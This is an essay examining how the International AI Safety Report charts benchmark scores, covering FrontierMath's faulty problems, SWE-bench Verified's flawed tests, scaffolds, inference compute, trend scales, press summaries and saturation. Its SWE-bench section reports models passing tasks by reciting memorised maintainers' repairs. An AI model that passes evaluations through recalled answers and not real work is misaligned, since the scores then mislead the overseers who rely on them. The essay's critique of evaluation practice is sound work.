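Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder than school competitions. Mathematicians wrote and vetted several hundred original problems, and Epoch AI has kept nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

One problem from the first public sample requires finding a degree-19 polynomial that satisfies several geometric conditions, then calculating its value at 19. The answer is a 25-digit whole number, which is too long to guess but which a computer can check instantly. That is why the problem requires a value instead of a proof.

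To answer, a model writes a short Python function that returns the result. It can reason and run code along the way, up to a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but it must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. As with MATH, the working doesn't count. When the first models tested solved at most 2% of the problems in 2024, the test's developers warned that a right answer didn't prove right reasoning. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reports that a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer to one problem accurately. The developers thought such shortcuts would fail on the great majority of problems.

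FrontierMath's problems are grouped into tiers, which explain why Bengio and colleagues have described the test in ways that seem to conflict. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and that Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues called FrontierMath a set of problems that take experts hours or days. Four months later, §1.3 of the 2026 Report presented a forecast about "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems", a description that is accurate only for the easiest part of the test.

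The label changes what the forecast seems to mean. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The forecast was probably about Tiers 1 to 3 as a whole, which include problems that take professionals hours, but the label makes it look like a modest prediction about university coursework. If it was about all three tiers, it was a bold prediction and still much too cautious, because Epoch AI reported a top score of 87% on the corrected version of those tiers in June 2026.

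The best evidence on human performance comes from a contest Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, in teams of four or five, had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and the teams collectively solved 35%. These scores are a useful baseline for a few hours' work, but they understate what mathematicians can do, because many of the problems need more time than the teams had.

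FrontierMath also had far more errors than anyone had reported when the 2026 Report came out. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after human review. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and dropped another 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Epoch AI called the errors small but critical, meaning that a slip in a problem statement or reference answer could make a correct solution count as wrong.

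The 2026 Report's FrontierMath line ends in November 2025, so it is based on the uncorrected problems. Epoch AI now adjusts such scores by assuming that 43% of the old Tiers 1 to 3 problems could not be solved as marked. This makes the best possible score 57%, and the 25% that Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 corresponds to about 44% of the valid problems. The chart therefore understated how much mathematics the models could do, but it ranked them more reliably, since rankings on the corrected test are similar.

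Epoch AI staff had already found smaller faults in January 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the grader had been rejecting correct solutions to one Tier 4 problem and that the statement of another was wrong. Tier 4 had only 50 problems at the time, so each was worth about two percentage points.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in January 2025 that OpenAI, which funded the test and has access to most of it, had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check this, but Epoch AI can look for a suspicious gap between scores on the problems OpenAI has access to and scores on those it has never seen.

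OpenAI announced that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath when it could use Python, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that Epoch AI's own test of the same model gave 11%. Such a gap is hard to interpret because either privileged access or ordinary differences in testing could produce it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more inference-time compute. The two also tested different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI misused its access.

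### SWE-bench Verified, from bug report to hidden tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real fixes to twelve open-source Python projects. Researchers at Princeton University published it in 2023. Many of the tasks turned out to be vague or unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents these 500 as a more reliable test.

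One task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of how software is organised. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The user attached a three-line example in which a variable was labelled as text, and asked for the diagram to show that label.

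The model receives this report and a copy of Pylint from before the problem was fixed. It has to find the relevant files among hundreds, work out why the hints get lost, and change the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests, which the model hasn't seen, on the changed program. The first group failed before the maintainers' repair and should now pass. The second group passed before and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

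This procedure fails in the Pylint task. The maintainers' repair added a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the bug report, and their tests import it by name. A model that repairs the diagrams perfectly but gives its function a different name will cause an import error and score zero before its repair is tested.

SWE-bench Verified has no human score to compare with. The maintainers solved every task, by definition, but they had no time limit and often had years of experience with the project. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that these estimates may be too low. When engineers attempted four of the tasks estimated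 to take less than 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, also found the selection of tasks narrow. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and five projects supply over 80%. Half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and few involve designing or adding features. They concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects without help. This skill is useful but much narrower than software engineering as a whole.

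### What the scaffold contributes

A model can't edit files by itself, so every SWE-bench score measures a model and a scaffold together. Some scaffolds generate several attempts and choose the most promising one.

Brand and Denain collected cases in which only the scaffold changed. GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1 model, while Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools. Part of that gap arises because some models call unfamiliar tools incorrectly and fail the task for that reason alone. More recent models are less sensitive to the scaffold, but Epoch AI still found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

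Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major upgrade to the institute's scaffold, computing environment and token limits on 12 February 2026. When staff re-tested important models, the scores rose significantly, although the models hadn't changed. The line in the 2026 Report's chart ends in November 2025, so it shows what models achieved with the older, weaker set-up. Epoch AI's default graph no longer includes those results.

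Other details of the set-up matter less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. This could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, but models have solved 11 of those tasks elsewhere, so the effect is probably tiny. Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history, because a model could otherwise look up the maintainers' fix.

### Faulty tests and remembered repairs

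In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, like the Pylint one. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, inspected 40 of them by hand and judged 14 to be invalid. They then applied that rate to the other tasks that few or no systems had solved.

OpenAI's audit eight months later was larger and its result was worse. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes taking the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and a further team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

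- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution, as in the Pylint case.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had never asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One task with over-broad tests comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The maintainers had fixed three separate problems in one function at the same time, but the benchmark's description covers only one, that the function misses zero as a solution to certain equations. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

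OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, but this is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose the tasks most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. That share is still well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate, and OpenAI's figure deserves more weight, given how many people examined each task. At that rate, a system that relied only on the bug reports could expect to score perhaps 84%, plus whatever it gained by guessing the maintainers' choices.

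The tests also pass some repairs that a professional would send back. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed solutions that the automatic grader had accepted, and they would not have added many of them to their software. The solutions came from Epoch AI's runs and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out the cases where the tests fail good repairs.

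The second problem in OpenAI's audit was that models could solve tasks by remembering the repairs. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. One Django task, for example, needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about six percentage points to the model's score. The true figure could be lower, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the right names, or higher, because remembering a repair would also help on ordinary tasks.

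OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, over 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce parts of the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2 produced the maintainers' exact repair to a Django login function from a short snippet of the bug report.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and named the file and method it came from.
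- Gemini 3 Flash knew only a task's identification number, and still supplied the description and the corrected line of code.

GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The transcripts prove that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI chose these transcripts as strong examples, and it didn't publish the share of tasks that each model remembered.

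The First Key Update had already cited a text-overlap analysis that suggested the same thing. That analysis is more systematic than a few transcripts, but "up to 35%" was the highest value it found, not the typical one. Readers can't use either result to subtract a fixed number of points from the scores in the chart.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer test on which its probes found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no model recited a complete repair from memory. OpenAI competes on the benchmark it criticised, but it also created that benchmark, and readers can check the faults it published against public code. Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but has since labelled it "Flawed". The 2026 Report appeared in the same month as OpenAI's audit, and SWE-bench Verified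 is the only programming test on its main chart.

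## How do the charts and summaries turn scores into a trend?

To turn separate scores into a trend, the writers have to decide when a line starts and ends, which systems belong on it and what scale to use. These decisions affect how fast AI seems to be improving even when every score is accurate. Many readers will see only a summary or a press release, so the choice of which numbers to include there also matters.

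### Dates, scales and baselines

Three charts in the First Key Update and the 2026 Report show recent test scores over time. Their captions contain the following information.

| | 2026 Report, four tests | First Key Update, Humanity's Last Exam | First Key Update, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to November 2025 | No dates | "Less than a year" |
| Systems | "Leading" | "Leading" in the caption, "various" in the title | "Best" |
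| Scores | None | None | 41% to over 60% |
| Human baseline | None | None | None |
| Margin of error | None | None | None |
| Scaffold or inference-time compute | None | None | None |
| Data source | Epoch AI | Scale AI | Epoch AI |

All the scores share a scale from 0% to 100%, but the usable part of that scale differs between benchmarks. Guessing earns about 25% on GPQA Diamond, while faulty questions limited scores to about 57% on the original FrontierMath and roughly 84% on SWE-bench Verified. A score of 50% is therefore a third of the way from guessing to perfect on GPQA Diamond, but nearly nine-tenths of the highest achievable score on the original FrontierMath.

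The 2026 chart starts in April 2023, before three of its four tests existed, but some of its lines may start later. In a table of scores from Epoch AI, the oldest model with a GPQA Diamond result is a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 31%. The oldest with a FrontierMath result is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, which scored 1%. If the 2026 chart uses the same data, its FrontierMath line covers about half the period.

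The SWE-bench Verified trend depends heavily on the dates chosen. The International AI Safety Report's (2025) press release for the First Key Update gives the best score as zero at the beginning of 2024, about 40% at the beginning of 2025 and over 60% in October. It adds that the score had passed 70% since the writers finalised the text. On these figures, the best score rose by about 3.3 points a month in 2024. In 2025 it rose by about 2.1 points a month if the line ends at 60%, or 3.2 if it ends at 70%. Most of the apparent slowdown had therefore disappeared by publication day, but a reader who took the charted score as current would still see it.

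Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem with its starting point. The First Key Update compares 26% in August 2025 with less than 5% for models released in early 2024, a rise of about 14 points a year. An article Bengio and colleagues published the same day puts the starting score of about 5% at the beginning of 2025, which makes the rise about 25 points a year. Both statements could be true if the best score barely changed during 2024.

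Human baselines have become less prominent. The 2025 Report used its long chart to show AI matching or passing people in language, vision, speech and mathematics. The 2026 Report cites its new score chart to support a similar claim, that AI systems perform at or above the level of human experts on standardised evaluations. The caption gives no human score, so readers have to look elsewhere for one to check the claim, and none exists for SWE-bench Verified.

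The missing margins of error matter less for the overall direction than for small steps near the top of a line, where a model sets a new record by a point or two and error bars would help most. If the scores are independent, SWE-bench Verified's rise from 41% to 60% is about six standard errors, and FrontierMath's rise from 10% to 25% is about five.

### Which systems count as leading

A line showing the best score to date can only rise or stay level, because a model that scores below the record doesn't affect it. Epoch AI's table includes the lower scores that such a line leaves out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on GPQA Diamond in March 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 two months later, and it scored 69% in one run and 76% in another. Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in July with 55%.

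The same table lists a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67%, between versions at 84% and 85%. A fall and recovery that large within three months probably came from the testing rather than the model, but a chart that shows only record scores would omit the drop whatever its cause.

"Leading" is also less precise than "best". Grok 4 had scored 87% on GPQA Diamond by July 2025, yet Bengio and colleagues reported 85% for leading models in October. That matches GPT-5's score, so they may have been describing the top group rather than the best model. The difference is small here, but it would be large on FrontierMath, where a statement that leading systems solved a quarter of the problems would be true of only one company. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25%, while no other company's model in the table scored above 12%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released after GPT-5, scored 5%.

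Picking the highest score also adds a small upward bias. Suppose five systems would each average 85% on a very large pool of similar questions, and each measured score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about three points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because all five systems answer the same 198 questions and their errors are therefore partly correlated. But the bias grows as more companies release strong models, so part of a slow rise near the top of a chart may come from testing more models.

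The best score is the right one to plot for policymakers concerned with misuse, because one capable system is enough to create a risk. But it is a poor guide to how well the system that a hospital or ministry is likely to use performs.

### One rising line, several causes

The 2026 Report's chart of s1 plots a single model's scores against inference-time compute instead of the date. The researchers could limit compute by cutting s1's reasoning short, or increase it by adding the word "Wait" when s1 was about to stop, which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. They did not retrain the model between points, so the rise in its scores came from the added computation alone.

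GPQA Diamond appears on both this chart and the main one, so a higher score on the main chart could come from a better model, longer reasoning, or both. Readers can't tell which from the caption.

Epoch AI's table suggests that the effect can be large. It lists four GPQA Diamond scores for Claude Sonnet 4, all with the same release date, ranging from 67% to 79%. That 12-point range is larger than the ten-point rise Bengio and colleagues reported for leading models between December 2024 and October 2025. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini has scores of 10%, 17% and 19%. Epoch AI doesn't label the settings in this table, but the scores most likely differ because the models used different amounts of reasoning.

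A line that mixes settings can even slope the wrong way. Epoch AI lists three GPQA Diamond scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 66% to 80%, and one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 74%. A line through each model's lowest score rises from 66% in February 2025 to 74% in September, while a line through the highest scores falls from 80% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score probably comes from a run with little or no extended reasoning, so the rising line is the better guide to the trend.

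Scaffolds also affect scores on SWE-bench Verified. Even without them, the effects of better models and more inference-time compute can't be fully separated, because developers train reasoning models to use the extra compute. The best GPQA Diamond score in Epoch AI's table rose from 54% at the start of September 2024 to 77% by mid-December, with OpenAI's o1. That increase is about two-fifths of the total rise between June 2023 and July 2025, but a graph can't show how much of it would remain if o1 had to answer immediately.

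Forecasts depend on this division. Bengio and colleagues note that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. They infer that developers probably have clever techniques left to discover and that capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau. This inference is weaker if much of the gain came from spending more on each answer, because repeating the gain would require another increase in spending. Falling prices offset some of that cost. The 2025 Report estimates that generating a million words with GPT-3 cost about $25 in 2022, and that a year later a model that performed equally well could do it for almost $1.

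Keeping the amount of computation fixed would make models easier to compare, but it can hide progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They allowed six OpenAI and Anthropic models five million tokens for a question from Humanity's Last Exam and ten million for a FrontierMath problem, while published tests typically allow about 64,000 and one million. The models could also replace earlier work with a summary when it became too long, and submit up to 999 answers.

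Scores on both tests kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models usually achieved more than older ones when given a large budget. A tight limit can therefore understate how much the latest models have improved. Epoch AI's limit on FrontierMath is a million tokens, so the line in the 2026 Report could understate their improvement too.

The FrontierMath part of the experiment used only 12 problems. In one version, the models were told whether each answer was correct and could keep trying, which exams don't normally allow. But the researchers also ran a version without that feedback, and repeated submissions improved results on all five main tests.

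McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of computing budgets and compare generations of models at the same budget. The International AI Safety Report could do this by plotting two lines for each test, one with a fixed modest budget and one with a generous budget. The gap between the lines would show how much performance depends on computation. Charts like this would cost far more, and Epoch AI would have to retest old models that companies may have withdrawn.

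### Three ways to measure the same year

Even if every point on the charts came from identical conditions, readers couldn't tell which field is advancing fastest by looking for the steepest line. The approximate figures that Bengio and colleagues published for 2025 show this.

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure a rise from an old score to a new one:

- **Points gained** is the new score minus the old one.
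- **Share of errors removed** is the points gained divided by the old error rate. GPQA Diamond's error rate fell from 25% to 15%, which removed 10 of every 25 errors, or 40%.
- **Gain in log-odds** uses the odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the score as a proportion. It is the natural logarithm of the new odds minus that of the old odds. FrontierMath's odds rose from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3. They tripled, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10.

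| Test | Change in the best or leading score | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41% to 60% | 19 | 32% | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% to 85% | 10 | 40% | 0.64 |
| FrontierMath | 10% to 25% | 15 | 17% | 1.10 |

Scores rose by the most points on SWE-bench Verified, errors fell by the largest proportion on GPQA Diamond, and log-odds rose the most on FrontierMath.

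The measures suit different purposes. Points are the simplest way to state how many more of a test's tasks a system can do. The share of errors removed matters more to someone who relies on the answers and has to catch the mistakes, because going from 75% to 85% leaves two-fifths fewer mistakes to catch. Log-odds come from a standard model of testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a system's ability and a question's difficulty. If all the questions are equally hard, the same increase in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the system's starting score.

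On a percentage axis, the same increase in log-odds adds more points in the middle than near either end. An increase of 1 takes a system from 5% to 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. If a system's ability, measured in log-odds, grew at a constant rate, its line would rise slowly at first, steepen in the middle and flatten near the top. SWE-bench Verified's scores were in the middle in 2025, which helps to explain why it gained the most points.

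The order also depends on which scores count as the bottom and top of each test. The next table repeats the calculation with the bottom set at 25% for GPQA Diamond, and the top set at 57% for FrontierMath and 84% for SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | Adjusted change | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49% to 71% | 23 | 44% | 0.96 |
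| GPQA Diamond | 67% to 80% | 13 | 40% | 0.69 |
| FrontierMath | 18% to 44% | 26 | 32% | 1.30 |

With these adjustments, FrontierMath now has the largest gain in percentage points as well as in log-odds, and SWE-bench Verified has the largest proportional drop in errors. GPQA Diamond, which previously had the largest proportional drop, no longer leads on any measure. The adjustments are rough, and 84% isn't a hard limit for SWE-bench Verified.

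Changing the end date has just as much effect. The GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath figures run to October 2025, but the 60% for SWE-bench Verified is from mid-2025. If the SWE-bench Verified line ends instead at the 70% in the October press release, its score rises by 29 percentage points, its error rate falls by 49% and its log-odds rise by 1.21. It then ranks first on all three measures if scores are not adjusted for guessing and faulty questions.

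These figures support the claim that AI improved on all three tests, since every measure shows a gain larger than chance would readily explain. They can't support the stronger claim that AI was improving faster at programming than at mathematics or science.

Comparing two periods on a single test is safer, but whether progress seems to be accelerating can still depend on the scale. In Epoch AI's table, the best GPQA Diamond score rose from 31% to 54% in the year to June 2024, then to 87% by July 2025. The gain grew from 23 points to 33, and in log-odds it grew even more sharply, from 0.96 to 1.74. If 25%, the score expected from guessing, counts as zero, the log-odds gains become 1.98 and 2.02, and the acceleration almost vanishes. The first of these adjusted gains is very uncertain, because 31% on a test this small is hard to distinguish from guessing. GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence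 that progress sped up, though the correction doesn't show that progress was steady.

### From the charts to the headlines

Few of the charted percentages appear in the summaries. The table compares the body of each document with its press release and its opening list of findings, which is called "Highlights" in the First Key Update and "Key developments" in the 2026 Report.

| Result | Body of the document | Opening list | Press release |
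|---|---|---|---|
| **First Key Update** | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 40% to over 60% | Over 60% | About 40% to over 60%, since risen to over 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 5% to about 26% | Absent | Absent |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Five of six problems | Gold-medal level | Absent |
| Length of software tasks | 18 minutes to over two hours, at 50% success | Absent | Absent |
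| **2026 Report** | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified, MATH and FrontierMath | On the main score chart | Absent | Absent |
| GPQA Diamond | Above PhD-level experts | Absent | Above PhD-level experts "on science benchmarks" |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Five of six problems | Gold-medal performance | Gold-medal performance |
| Length of software tasks | 20 to 30 minutes at 80% success, 2.5 hours at 50% | About half an hour | "Multiple hours" |

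The October 2025 Highlights include one of the two charted tests, SWE-bench Verified, with the caveat that success rates on more realistic workplace tasks remained low. The press release gives the same percentage but omits the test's name and the caveat, and calls the test "a set of real-world software engineering problems". In the body, but not in the Highlights or the release, Bengio and colleagues describe those problems as small to medium-sized and report evidence that models had memorised some of them.

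Their article covered the same year of progress as the press release but used entirely different tests: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with 50% success. It also included the warning about workplace tasks.

By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report had stopped using test percentages in its opening list of key developments. The list instead cites the Olympiad result and coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Both are easier to understand than 60% on an unfamiliar test because they include a human comparison. This is probably an improvement for a policymaker who has only a minute to read.

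The Olympiad result is less useful for measuring the speed of progress because it comes from six problems in one contest, and a system either reaches a medal threshold or misses it. Google DeepMind had announced in 2024 that its systems built specially for mathematics reached the silver-medal standard, so the medals show one step up in a year but not how large it was. Elsewhere in the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems perform at gold-medal level in "mathematics competitions", though they cite only one.

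The coding figure does come from a trend, though not from the main score chart. The list says AI agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In §1.3, Bengio and colleagues give a success rate of about 80% for the half-hour tasks, which METR's researchers estimated from tests on software tasks of varying length. "Reliably" therefore means that an agent fails about one time in five. If a project needed three such tasks and the failures were independent, the agent would complete all three about 51% of the time.

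Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in §1.3 that an 80% success rate is probably too low for agents to work alone in many professional settings, but the opening list includes neither the percentage nor that warning. The list's half-hour figure is also at the top of the Report's range. For the same success rate, §1.2 gives 25 minutes and the technical supplement gives about 20 to 30.

The February press release, as AAP carried it, instead describes some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". That is compatible with the Report's estimate at 50% success, which is about five times as long as its estimate at 80%. But the release gives no success rate, so a journalist comparing it with the list of key developments would find two very different claims about the same ability and no explanation. Within days, the Office of the Chair issued an updated release that listed two changes,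 a link to the Report and an extra quotation.

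## What does the report do when a test is nearly solved?

A score chart can show progress only while the best systems still get enough questions wrong to leave room for improvement. By late 2025, scores on some of the tests in the International AI Safety Report had little room left to rise, and none of the report's editions explains what is done with a test at that point.

### When is a test saturated?

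The clearest sign that a test is nearly solved is a near-perfect score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the abstract reasoning puzzles that the Chair charted in January 2025. No future model can beat that score by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Faulty questions can also put the ceiling well below 100%, as they did on the original FrontierMath, where it was about 57%.

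A test can stop ranking the best systems before they reach either limit. Suppose one model scores 92% on GPQA Diamond and another scores 94%. With 198 questions, the difference is about four questions. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 198 + 0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 198),

or about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself. To pass the usual 95% standard, the second model would need to lead by about nine questions.

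In practice both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But even if the higher-scoring model got four more questions right and missed none that the other got right, the evidence that it is better would be weak. If the models were equally good, all four differences would still favor the same model one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

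The real scores are closer together than those in this example. *GPQA Diamond*, a list of developer-reported results on There's AI For That, has six models from December 2025 to April 2026 scoring between 93.2% and 94.4%, so first place and sixth are fewer than three questions apart.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in one definition. It calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but score far below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. Reaching human level doesn't count as saturation, because models can pass the human baseline and still differ from one another.

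### How quickly do benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues applied their definition to 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew candidates from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited papers. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models by the gap's standard error to get a ratio, *R*. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with its standard error.

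The index was at least 0.7, which counts as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated by this measure, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups isn't statistically significant, but the 43% figure means a new test had a good chance of becoming unable to rank the best models within two years.

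The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions to keep very large tests from dominating the results, so GPQA Diamond counts as 14 questions instead of 198. They sort the benchmarks into five bands, and only 18% stayed in the same band when they used the full number of questions, although the order changed little. The choice hardly matters for GPQA Diamond, where the top five scores on the developers' list give an index of 0.99 with the square root and 0.89 with all 198 questions.

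The index can also be as high for a test that models mostly fail as for one they have solved, because it uses the highest score so far as the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none. These scores give an index of 0.78, which is in the "high" band, even though 97% of the problems remain unsolved.

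Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping questions private slows saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than others of similar age. Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, is both private and expert-written, but models have still nearly solved it. OpenAI reported in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the corrected version of Tier 4. Days later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

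### What the writers did about it

The 2026 Report deals with ageing tests mainly in its text. In the key points of §1.2, Bengio and colleagues write that many common evaluations are outdated, contaminated or too narrow, so they give limited insight into real-world performance. They don't say which of the charted tests they consider outdated.

The report mentions MMLU in only one sentence but keeps MATH on the main chart to show the jump that came with reasoning systems. That is a sensible use of an old test, but OpenAI's o1 had already scored about 95% on MATH in 2024, so the line probably had almost no room to rise during the chart's final year.

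The International AI Safety Report also added harder tests to its charts, first Humanity's Last Exam and then FrontierMath. It mentions newer benchmarks based on economically valuable tasks and remote work as a possible answer to the evaluation gap, but charts none of them.

No caption on the score charts in the First Key Update or the 2026 Report marks a test as saturated, gives a practical ceiling, or notes that small gaps near the top mean little. A reader who sees the MATH line level off can't tell from the caption whether AI stopped improving or the test ran out of hard questions.

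### Keeping a solved test or replacing it

The best reason to keep a solved test is that it shows progress over a longer period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, notes that individual benchmarks saturate so quickly that long-term trends are hard to study. If the Report replaced each test as soon as models mastered it, every chart would cover only a year or two. The MATH line lets a policymaker see models go from weak at a skill to nearly mastering it, which no new test can show yet.

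A solved test can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues argue that if the test is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the skill. That result is useful to an official deciding whether AI can handle school-competition mathematics, even if the test no longer shows which model is best.

The main argument against keeping a nearly solved test on the chart is that its flat line looks like stalled progress. A rise from 94% to 97% halves the number of errors, but most readers would hardly notice it on a scale from 0% to 100%.

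Replacing the test creates the opposite distortion. Designers of a new benchmark usually choose tasks that current models fail, so the newest line starts near the bottom however capable the models are. A report that always charted the newest test would seem to show AI just starting to learn. In the same week of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering fields from chip design to law, on which the best model scores 12%.

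Scores on a new benchmark can be low because of its rules as well as its difficulty. On FrontierMath Erdős, each model has one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, and it must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding the argument. For an earlier Erdős problem, an AI-generated proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. With larger budgets, varied set-ups and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems instead of two, but the total cost rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000.

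Changing the tests can also change how far apart developers appear. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of model performance. Among other changes, it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond and removed saturated questions from another test. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. The old tests probably hid part of the gap, though the new ones also measure different skills.

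Stricter scoring can sometimes make an easy test useful again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from two points to about 12, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

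Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right about 89% of the time. But the stricter score is closer to what a hospital or ministry needs to know, and it would work for GPQA Diamond or MATH without new questions.

On balance, the report was right to keep MATH, but it should have labelled the test as nearly solved. A shaded band near the top of each line could show where differences between models stop being meaningful, and the band could sit lower for tests with faulty questions. When the report adds a harder test, it could chart it alongside the old one for at least one edition and include older models' scores on both. Readers could then see that a fall from 98% to 3% comes from a change of test.

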